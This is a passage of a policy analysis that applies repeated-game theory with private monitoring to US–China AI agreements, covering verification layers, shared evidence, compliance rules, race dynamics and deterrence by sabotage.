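One of the two remedies in the 1998 papers is to make sure that no player's report affects its own payoff. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, explains that punishment in these models is sometimes a payment from one player to another, with the amount depending on what the remaining players reported. This requires at least three players and may suit governments badly. Park (2009), in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, notes that governments rarely compensate each other for breaking trade agreements, and that a country has little wish to accuse another of a violation that does not affect it.

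The other remedy is delay, in which the players store their signals and announce them together after a fixed number of periods. Suppose A receives a monthly report on B that is right nine times in ten, and a yearly review leads to sanctions only if at least six of the twelve reports are bad. B would fail about one review in 1,800 if it complied all year, and would almost certainly fail if it cheated every month. Compte finds that with two players, delay can almost always bring cooperation close to full efficiency, though his folk theorem requires three.

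Delay gives a player a new reason to cheat if it can guess how the review is going. If B knew that its first eight months had produced no more than one bad report, it could cheat for the last four and be certain to pass. Compte avoids this by assuming that the players' signals are essentially independent, so nobody learns about the other side's record before the review. Obara warns that even a slight correlation can be a serious obstacle in long reviews, and offers a way around it. Two governments that photograph the same data centers would have correlated signals.

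### Checking one report against another

Correlation also helps because each side can compare the other's report with its own evidence. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, give an example with the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma used here. Each player sees either a red or a blue signal. Both colors are equally likely whatever the players do, so neither player can learn anything about the other's conduct from its own signal alone. If both cooperate, the colors differ only with a small probability 2ε, but if either defects, they differ half the time.

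Without talk, cooperation is impossible at any discount factor, because a player that defects does not change what its rival expects to see. With talk, the players can announce their colors after each round, cooperate as long as the announcements have always matched, and defect forever after the first mismatch. A player that cooperated has no reason to lie, since lying would raise the chance of a mismatch from 2ε to at least one half. A player that defected cannot cover it up, because it no longer knows which color its rival saw. Whatever it announces, the chance of a mismatch is one half. The average payoff per period is

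2(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + 2δε)

At δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1.69, or 16.9 in total. The arrangement works for any δ above one half if ε is small enough. Sugaya's folk theorem implies that sufficiently patient players can usually cooperate without talk, but Awaya and Krishna show that, at a fixed level of patience, talk can still determine whether players cooperate.

Talk would fail if the pattern were reversed, so that the colors nearly always matched when both players defected and matched only half the time otherwise. A player could then defect, announce a color at random and leave the same record as an honest cooperator. Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *The Nash Threats Folk Theorem With Communication and Approximate Common Knowledge*, describe a similar trick, in which a player makes each announcement with the right frequency but ignores its actual signals. A government that reported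 an alarm at random in one month out of ten would have about the expected number of alarms, and only a comparison with someone else's evidence would reveal the trick.

For an AI agreement, this suggests cross-checking what each state can know about the same events. A's secret reports on B and B's secret reports on A cover different conduct, so if their errors are independent, they can't be checked against each other. But B could declare what its chips did last month, and A could check the declaration against its own measurements of the same chips. A cheating operator would have to invent a log that fits measurements it has not seen, while an honest one could copy from its records. This is an inference from Awaya and Krishna's example, and it fits imperfectly because a state that knows its own equipment well might predict what the instruments will record and invent a convincing log.

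Reports are more likely to match if they leave out detail. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine, two business partners each see one of four levels of output. If they announce the exact level, their announcements match with probability 5/12. If they announce only whether output was in the lower or upper half, the probability rises to 2/3. But the vaguer announcements reveal less about how hard each partner worked.

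Their theorem shows that two players with almost-public signals can achieve nearly any outcome that both prefer to the one-shot equilibrium, if they are patient and make suitable announcements. When the announcements differ, the players sometimes switch to permanent defection, which gives each a reason to report the signal its rival most likely saw. The announcements must also help distinguish one player's cheating from the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, this takes at least three possible messages, perhaps "no breach", "breach by A" and "breach by B".

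### Leaving the verdict to a third party

These models leave out some reasons governments have to withhold information, such as the need to protect secret sources, described earlier. A government might also gain from a false accusation if sanctions fell only on the accused. A neutral body could reduce both problems by issuing its own findings.

Park studies this possibility for the World Trade Organization (WTO). Countries in his model can secretly raise trade barriers, and each gets a noisy private signal of what the other has done. The WTO helps even if it knows no more than the countries do, because its verdict is public. Without it, punishments must give each country a reason to start one only when its own signal warrants it, which limits how long they can last. The WTO removes that limit. The best punishment is then the shortest possible one, falling more heavily on one side, if punishments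 are rarely triggered, and a permanent tariff war if they are triggered often. In Park's numerical comparison, the WTO is most useful when signals are fairly accurate.

Even without the WTO, the countries in Park's model punish hidden trade barriers with announced tariffs. This avoids some of the confusion described earlier, in which one state's punishment looks to the other like an unprovoked breach. Similarly, if a government suspected its rival of a secret training run, the rival would find an announced export ban easier to understand as punishment than a secret training run in return.

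A joint body could also combine the governments' private evidence. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2014), in *Robustness of public equilibria in repeated games with private monitoring*, study games in which a public device pools players' private signals into one public signal. An earlier version, *Informational Smallness and Private Monitoring in Repeated Games, Second Version*, explains that players are easier to keep honest if each believes its own signal is unlikely to change the pooled signal much. That is hard to arrange when two governments supply all the evidence, and Obara notes that the result needs at least three players. If the body also used its own inspectors, commercial satellite images and reports from other countries, each government's evidence would be less decisive.

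Pooling data can make signals more accurate as well as more alike. Suppose two instruments monitor a site, each is right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. If a joint body announces a violation only when both instruments show one, false alarms fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. The body misses 19 percent of violations instead of 10 percent, but at δ = 0.9 the agreement's value under grim trigger still rises from about 10.5 to 18.3. Seeing the same false alarms helps governments coordinate, as the earlier examples showed, but a joint verdict based on independent sources lets them coordinate with far fewer false alarms.

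### How AI proposals would share evidence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without approval. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at 40 percent of top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

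The United States and China would control the agreement through an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would give both governments information about declared training runs. If a run needed approval, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before it could start. Each government would therefore know what evidence the other had seen and what it had decided. The written approval would work like the public announcements in the theory, except that the inspectors would have the same code and data to check.

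Each government would keep its own intelligence effort, which Scher and colleagues present as a way to satisfy both sides while giving up as little autonomy as possible. This would probably help governments detect cheating, but most of what each learned about covert projects would be private. The states' signals would therefore match most closely for declared runs. Before the states could act together on an undeclared run, the government that found it would have to share its evidence or persuade the joint body to investigate.

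The AI Futures Project's plan, described in *Introducing Plan A*, relies more on direct mutual inspection. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and establish common knowledge of where existing chips are. Companies would move nearly all existing chips to licensed data centers, and each country could send auditors to the other's data centers. Monitoring equipment would show both sides what the chips were doing. The plan also includes a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries would raise at the same time, which is easier to coordinate than separate judgments about how fast each may go.

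Mutual audits are not automatically public in the game-theoretic sense. Beijing would know which sites American auditors visited, but it might not know what they concluded unless they had to announce a result. Scher and colleagues' requirement of written approval would solve this problem. Neither plan can make a hidden chip's location common knowledge.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways, or layers, of verifying rules on large-scale AI, meaning uses of thousands of chips for several months. The table summarises the layers, and its third column is an inference from the theory.

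| Layer | How it works | Could both governments see the result? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | Yes, if both trust the chips | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | Yes | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
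| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help check declared work | Yes | Unsolved technical problems and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Only if a joint body shares the report | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Yes, if both sides attend | Staff may lie successfully |
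| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Usually not | Other parties find it hard to verify |

The layers that would make the two sides' signals most alike are the least ready. Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that states could get around the other three until researchers make substantial progress. *Introducing Plan A* more optimistically estimates that its monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely heavily on private evidence at first.

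The devices would also mostly cover known sites. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers as a separate task from checking declared ones. Of their six layers, the ones that rely on people would be used for much of the search.

### Three rules for judging compliance

An agreement can also reduce the harm from mismatched signals. Three rules can be inferred from Mailath and Morris's theorem that strict bounded-recall strategies survive when signals are close enough to public, though the theorem itself is not about treaties. Governments would need these rules most when each acts on its own evidence. If every finding is public and both sides trust it, a longer memory causes no confusion.

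Governments could **judge compliance over a rolling window**, so that their responses depend only on findings from a fixed recent period, such as the last twelve months. At the 98 percent match rate used earlier, there is a 78 percent chance that twelve monthly readings all match, compared with 48 percent for 36 readings. A rolling window also improves on a yearly review because the record never resets, which leaves no safe time to cheat at the end of the year.

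Starting the twelve-month clock when both sides receive a finding, rather than when the violation happened, would stop a cheating state from waiting until the evidence expires. Evidence that surfaced three years late would still count for a full twelve months. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) prove folk theorems for games in which information arrives after random delays, which suggests that late evidence need not make cooperation impossible. A continuing violation can also produce new evidence. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would have to run for years to complete a banned training run, and inspectors could find it in any month.

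A state could still cheat occasionally and stay below the number of bad reports that triggers a response. In the example with monthly reports, a state that cheated in four months out of twelve would reach the trigger of six bad reports only 13 percent of the time. Lowering the trigger to four would raise that to 83 percent, but a fully compliant state would then face a response in 2.6 percent of twelve-month periods. Changing the length of the window does not remove this trade-off.

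**Governments can make their signals more alike by fixing coarse categories in advance.** They are more likely to agree on whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations than on whether it was dangerous. Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits as a way to prevent disputes over what words mean. They cite as precedent the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

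However, coarse categories can hide small breaches, and small lawful activities may add up to a large one. Under the draft treaty's limits on training, a developer could run 100 experiments, each just below 10²² operations, without needing approval for any of them. Together they would use almost as much computing as the largest permitted run. Scher and colleagues would restrict research separately, but that restriction is harder to verify. A finer scale would catch more of these cases but cause more disputes. The better compromise is to put the boundaries where small breaches do little harm and leave a gap between permitted and prohibited activity.

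Better algorithms would make any fixed limit too generous, so the agreement could set a schedule for lowering it. Both sides would then know which limit applied each month. Scher and colleagues would also let the head of the technical body tighten some limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, so if the two governments disagreed, both would know that the old limit would return.

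Every response should have an end date, because a sanction that lasts until one government feels reassured leaves the other unsure when it will end. But an end date alone does not guarantee bounded recall. As with the earlier two-period punishment, the two states may disagree about when the punishment started. It would be safer to tie the response to recent findings, including those that arrive while it is in force. For example, sanctions could end after two good findings in a row.

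This would work badly if the states responded by abandoning the limits. In the running example, only one report in five is good while both states exceed the limits, so two good reports in a row would take 30 rounds on average. If both states kept to the limits while one suspended chip sales to the other, nine reports in ten would be good, and the wait would average 2.3 rounds. Governments should therefore prefer sanctions that everyone can see and that leave the limits in force, like Park's tariffs.

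Short penalties may not deter a state that expects a large gain. In the running example at δ = 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection after a bad shared report were enough to deter a gain of 1. If the gain doubles to 2, the penalty must last five rounds. Even permanent mutual defection cannot deter a gain above about 3.8.

At that point, better detection deters more than a longer penalty. If the report were good only 10 percent of the time when one state cheated, permanent defection would deter gains of up to about 7.6. For AI, the agreement could also require the violator to shut down an illegal cluster before sanctions end, since inspectors can check whether the cluster is still running. They cannot easily check that a state has deleted every copy of an illegally trained model, so the gain from a completed training run may outlast any temporary response.

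### What inspections can give away

All of this assumes that states will accept the monitoring. Coe and Vaynman warn that inspections can expose weaknesses, which suggests that states will often refuse. They argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to show whether each side is complying, but that each side will tolerate only so much before the danger outweighs the benefit. If verification requires more transparency than is safe, there will be no agreement, even if both states would prefer mutual limits to an arms race.

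In the example with two instruments, the joint verdict made the agreement worth about 18.3 instead of 10.5, a gain of 7.8. A state would be better off refusing the second instrument if it expected to lose more than that from the information the instrument gave its rival.

AI inspections could expose two kinds of secret. The first is where the chips are. Large data centers are already visible from space, so declaring them reveals little, but a list of smaller sites could help an attacker. Gathering scattered chips into a few monitored facilities, as Scher and colleagues propose, would make them easier to inspect but also easier to bomb or sabotage. Some strategists see sabotage as an alternative to an agreement, so a state would be more cautious about supplying the list.

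The other kind of information is how the models work. Under the draft treaty, a state that wanted approval for a training run would have to show inspectors all its code and data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. They propose supervising and logging access, protecting against copying, and barring inspectors from taking storage devices away. Those measures would make it hard to steal a large data set, but an inspector could still remember a new training method.

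The reply to Coe and Vaynman is that inspectors may not need to see the secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that devices vetted by both sides collect data from the chips. Small computing clusters, secured by both sides, would then analyse the data confidentially. The analysis could check whether the declared code accounts for the chips' activity, without showing the code to the rival. Baker and colleagues would also monitor only large-scale computing, not smaller projects.

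If such a system gave both governments only a verdict of "match" or "mismatch", it would both reduce exposure and make their signals more alike. That would weaken the trade-off for code and data, though much of the technology does not exist yet. It would do less to hide the chips' locations. Scher and colleagues argue that with current technology, inspectors must know where chips are and have physical access to them, and that owners could probably get around remote checks.

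A mismatch would also make confidentiality harder to keep. The accused state might have cheated, or a sensor might have failed. If the verdict alone could not settle which, an innocent state might have to either reveal its code to clear its name or accept a penalty.

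## Does a repeated game describe an AI race?

A state has reason to accept an undeserved penalty only if it expects future cooperation to be worth more. All the rules described so far depend on that expectation, so they assume the rivalry will continue. If one side could win the AI race outright, it would have little to fear from anything its rival did afterwards.

### How long can detection take?

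Suppose that each year there is a 30 percent chance of one side gaining a decisive lead, and that the states have no other reason to discount the future. The 30 percent is an illustration, not a forecast. If a violation brings a response after t years, the chance that the rivalry is still open by then is 0.7ᵗ, so the discount factor is

δ = 0.7ᵗ

One period of the game is now the time a state needs to detect a violation and respond. The earlier thresholds still apply if all payoffs grow in proportion to the length of the period.

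| Detection lag | δ | Largest gain from cheating that grim trigger deters |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.7 |

In the running example, where cheating gains a state 1, a two-year lag puts δ below even grim trigger's minimum of 0.588. Grim trigger works for lags of up to about 18 months, and the one-period rule works for lags of roughly 9 to 14 months. With six-month rounds, the states are too patient for the one-period rule, but they could respond to the report from two rounds ago, which brings the effective δ back to 0.70.

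These limits depend heavily on the assumed yearly chance of a decisive lead. Grim trigger could tolerate a lag of five years if that chance were 10 percent, but only nine months if it were 50 percent.

Waiting longer may also improve the evidence. The 0.588 threshold applies if a cheating state still gets a good report half the time. If two years of photographs, purchases and defections reduced that share to less than a third, grim trigger would work even at a δ of 0.49. A government should therefore sometimes prefer a slow, reliable report to a quick, unreliable one. After a little more than three years, however, δ falls below one third and even flawless evidence is useless.

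The prospect of a decisive lead also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose the lag is one year, and a year of cheating raises a state's chance of winning outright by 10 percentage points. If winning is worth V more than staying in the agreement, the gain from cheating is 1 + 0.1V. Grim trigger fails once V exceeds about 5.1, which is slightly less than the total value of the agreement. A government that expected victory to bring lasting dominance would probably put V much higher.

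### Would a lead be decisive?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts but would still face their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome those weapons too. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly end the repeated game. Under subnuclear dominance, the weaker state could still harm the stronger one, although the payoffs would no longer be equal.

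Experts don't agree on how likely either outcome is. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security and found none who were confident they could predict AI's effects. The paper links some questions, including whether a decisive advantage is possible, to technical uncertainties.

Recent progress suggests that a given lag matters more than it used to. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence of rapid gains in the abilities that AI research requires. One common measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, for example, they would grow threefold during a six-month lag, tenfold in a year and a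 hundredfold in two years. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons and found that their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, though the horizons themselves were less certain.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that settled the rivalry, the implied chance of the rivalry ending in a given year would be about 31 to 60 percent. At 60 percent, grim trigger could tolerate a lag of only seven months.

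That calculation probably overstates the risk for states that have an agreement, because the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and an agreement would be meant to produce one. A breakthrough also might not produce a lasting lead, so the rivalry could continue. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

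Lifland and colleagues' largest source of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They report that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. At twice the old rate, a year of undetected work would produce what used to take two years. A covert project with few chips would probably gain less.

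In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is only moderately more inclined to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards until it reaches superintelligence. He argues that research has already roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still slow progress later, in which case a leader would need many more chips to pull away, and its rival might notice them.

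Performance in actual use also appears to lag behind the benchmark trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

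Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than capabilities will. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, saying that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it.

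Whether the game could outlast a large lead in AI capabilities depends partly on the kind of advantage the lead provides. A cyberweapon could work without much social change, but Hendrycks and colleagues list it under subnuclear dominance. Their examples of weapons that might defeat a nuclear deterrent include sensors that make submarines visible and an effective missile defense. A state would have to build and deploy those, which would take time and might alert its rival. This is a reason to think the game could outlast such a lead, unless superintelligence made a faster route possible.

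### Do the two governments expect the same future?

The discount factor depends on what governments believe. A critic of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by perhaps eight months. He is unsure whether that lead will grow, whether it would bring dominance, or whether China would recognise the danger if it did. One of the scenario's authors replied that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. That may persuade the trailing state to negotiate, but an agreement has to deter both states from breaking it, and the leading state has less future cooperation to lose if it expects to win soon.

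Expectations about later years can also undermine an agreement now. Suppose both governments were certain that, from 2029 on, the yearly chance of a decisive lead would stay above two thirds. With a one-year lag, even perfect evidence could not sustain cooperation from then on. In 2028, neither state would have any future cooperation to lose, so both would cheat. Each could foresee this in 2027 and would cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Cooperation can survive a known risk that the game will end, but not certainty about when cooperation will fail.

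An agreement could avoid that outcome by lowering the risk. If the yearly chance were 50 percent in an open race but only 10 percent while both states complied, each would have much more to gain from complying than forecasts of an open race suggest. Getting both governments to believe the lower figure at the same time would be difficult.

### Changing technology

The earlier calculations keep the payoffs and the quality of the reports fixed, but AI could change both. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of advances at the old rate, which might expose submarines designed to stay hidden for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, that AI generates elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions and capabilities.

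Under grim trigger, the minimum δ depends on q, the chance of a good report when one state cheats. If better detection reduced q from 0.5 to 0.2, the minimum δ would fall from 0.588 to 0.435. If better concealment raised q to 0.8, it would rise to 0.91. With a one-year lag and the 30 percent risk, the agreement would hold at a q of 0.2 but fail at 0.8.

A hidden improvement in detection makes signals less public, as other secret intelligence does. If A developed software that recognises camouflaged data centers, announcing it would help B predict A's reports but would also encourage B to find better camouflage. An agreement would therefore probably need regular updates to its list of approved sensors and to how both sides interpret the sensors' readings.

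### Companies as well as states

The model has two players, and each knows what it has done. That assumption was reasonable for the missile silos that SALT I counted, because governments controlled them. But private companies build most leading AI systems, and a company might break an agreement without its government's knowledge.

Suppose a complying state has five AI companies, each with a 2 percent chance per period of an unauthorised violation. If the companies act independently, the chance of at least one violation per period is almost 10 percent. If these violations are as visible as deliberate ones, the chance of a good report while both governments comply falls from 90 percent to about 86 percent. Grim trigger's minimum δ then rises to 0.63, which shortens the longest tolerable lag from 18 months to between 15 and 16.

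The harder problem is that a government may not know how its own country looks to its rival. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or an iPhone is enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. A foreign intelligence service could therefore learn about a company's violation before regulators at home did. If the rival state then responded, the company's government would see the response as unprovoked. Licensing and on-site monitoring could reduce this problem by making sure that a government learned what its companies were doing no later than its rival did.

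Governments aren't single players over time, either. The *AI 2040* critic suggests that Beijing might worry about what an unstable American president would do with the power to disable both countries' computing. A leader who expects to leave office soon may also care less than the state as a whole about cooperation five years later.

### How could anyone measure ε?

No published work appears to have measured ε for intelligence on AI programs, so the figures used here, such as a 98 percent match between reports, are assumptions. An accuracy estimate for a single source cannot replace them.

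One way to start would be an exercise with two teams of analysts, one using sources available to Washington and the other using those available to Beijing. Both would examine the same data centers, chip shipments and models, and classify each as compliant, in violation or unclear. Each team would also estimate the chance that the other had reached the same verdict. To fit the definition of ε, the exercise would have to include simulated violations and report separately how often the teams agreed on each verdict.

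A rough measurement might be enough for some rules. At δ = 0.7, the one-period rule requires a state to be only 36 percent sure of a match after a bad report. If the other team shared 20 of one team's 30 alarms, the match rate would be 67 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 47 to 83 percent, so even the low end would meet the requirement. Showing with the same confidence that ε was no more than 0.01 would be much harder, because it would take about 300 alarms without a mismatch.

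As a historical check, researchers could compare declassified American and Soviet assessments of the same silos or weapons tests, and note when each side learned what the other had concluded. Commercial estimates of AI data centers are more recent, but comparing them would probably underestimate ε because the analysts share many public sources and have no secret ones.

Two states with access to the same evidence may still interpret it differently. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. Those researchers were cooperating and could talk to each other, unlike rival intelligence services. An exercise that tested agreement only on easy cases, such as whether a building exists, would therefore miss an important source of mismatch.

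### Deterrence by sabotage

If governments can't rely on future punishment or matching signals, they might try to stop a dangerous project directly. Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (now Meta's AI chief) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

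The threatened response can escalate in steps. A rival might begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues think defenders would struggle to prevent this. Building underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

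They argue that this form of deterrence already exists and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. They consider a voluntary halt implausible because militaries want the capabilities it would restrict, and each side would fear that the other was working in secret. They think a treaty without verification or the threat of force would fail for the same reason.

In game-theoretic terms, sabotage reduces the gain from cheating instead of taking away later cooperation. Let G be what a violator gains if its project succeeds, L what it loses if a rival disables it, and s the chance that the rival does so in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

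s > G/(G + L)

This condition has no discount factor, so sabotage could deter a state that expected to win the race within a year. It also doesn't require the rival to have the same evidence. If A sees a dangerous project in B, A can attack without working out whether B knows what A has seen.

However, sabotage depends even more on fast detection. Suppose a covert project needs one year, the chance of discovery is constant over time, and discovery takes two years on average. The rival would then have only a 39 percent chance of finding the project before it finished. Even if every attack succeeded, the violator's loss would have to be more than 1.5 times its possible gain to deter it. Losing a training run would hardly be enough if the prize was dominance. A state with poor intelligence on its rival would therefore have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on many data centers or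 on assets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can readily find undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence supports this claim for very large sites that nobody is trying to hide, but much less so for sites of 10 megawatts and below. If algorithmic progress moves dangerous projects into smaller buildings, sabotaging them in time will become harder.

False alarms are also more dangerous when the response is an attack. If each of two states had only a 1 percent chance per year of mistakenly attacking the other, there would be an 18 percent chance of at least one such attack in a decade. The innocent state would see the attack as unprovoked, and so might a government that didn't know about a real violation by one of its companies. If the attacked state retaliated, the attacker could take that as proof of hostile intent, much as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's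 model of private misreadings.

Covert sabotage creates another private signal. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which provides cover for many cyberattacks. That may limit the diplomatic damage, but a state that mistakes sabotage for bad luck won't learn to stop whatever provoked it. A state may also mistake bad luck for sabotage. Suppose a rival ruins 5 percent of a state's large training runs, and 20 percent of the rest fail for ordinary reasons. Sabotage would then cause only about 21 percent of the failures, so a state that retaliated after every failure would usually be wrong.

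The *AI 2040* critic raises a related objection to that scenario's plan, under which the United States and China could each destroy the other's computing capacity. In a nuclear standoff, radar can detect a launch, and each side knows the other has radar. AI has no equally clear warning sign. The critic compares the situation to learning about a missile launch from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. He also warns that a state could destroy its rival's computing capacity for unrelated reasons, for instance because its own economy depended less on AI chips. Both objections also apply to MAIM, which the critic doesn't discuss.

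*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a partial answer. Under MAIM, experts don't have to agree, because a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. Because those beliefs are private, states may be more cautious about starting such projects, but they also can't be sure which lawful projects are safe from sabotage.

To reduce mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge and the steps of escalation to be clearly communicated. B would then know how A responds to a dangerous project, but not whether A currently thinks B has one. Their other proposals address that gap more directly. States would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of relying on espionage alone. AI systems might eventually examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules.

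With those additions, MAIM needs much of the same shared evidence as an agreement. The inspections would also have to be quick. A state that thinks its rival's project is two months from completion can't wait three months for a joint finding, so it would have to decide whether to attack based only on its own intelligence.
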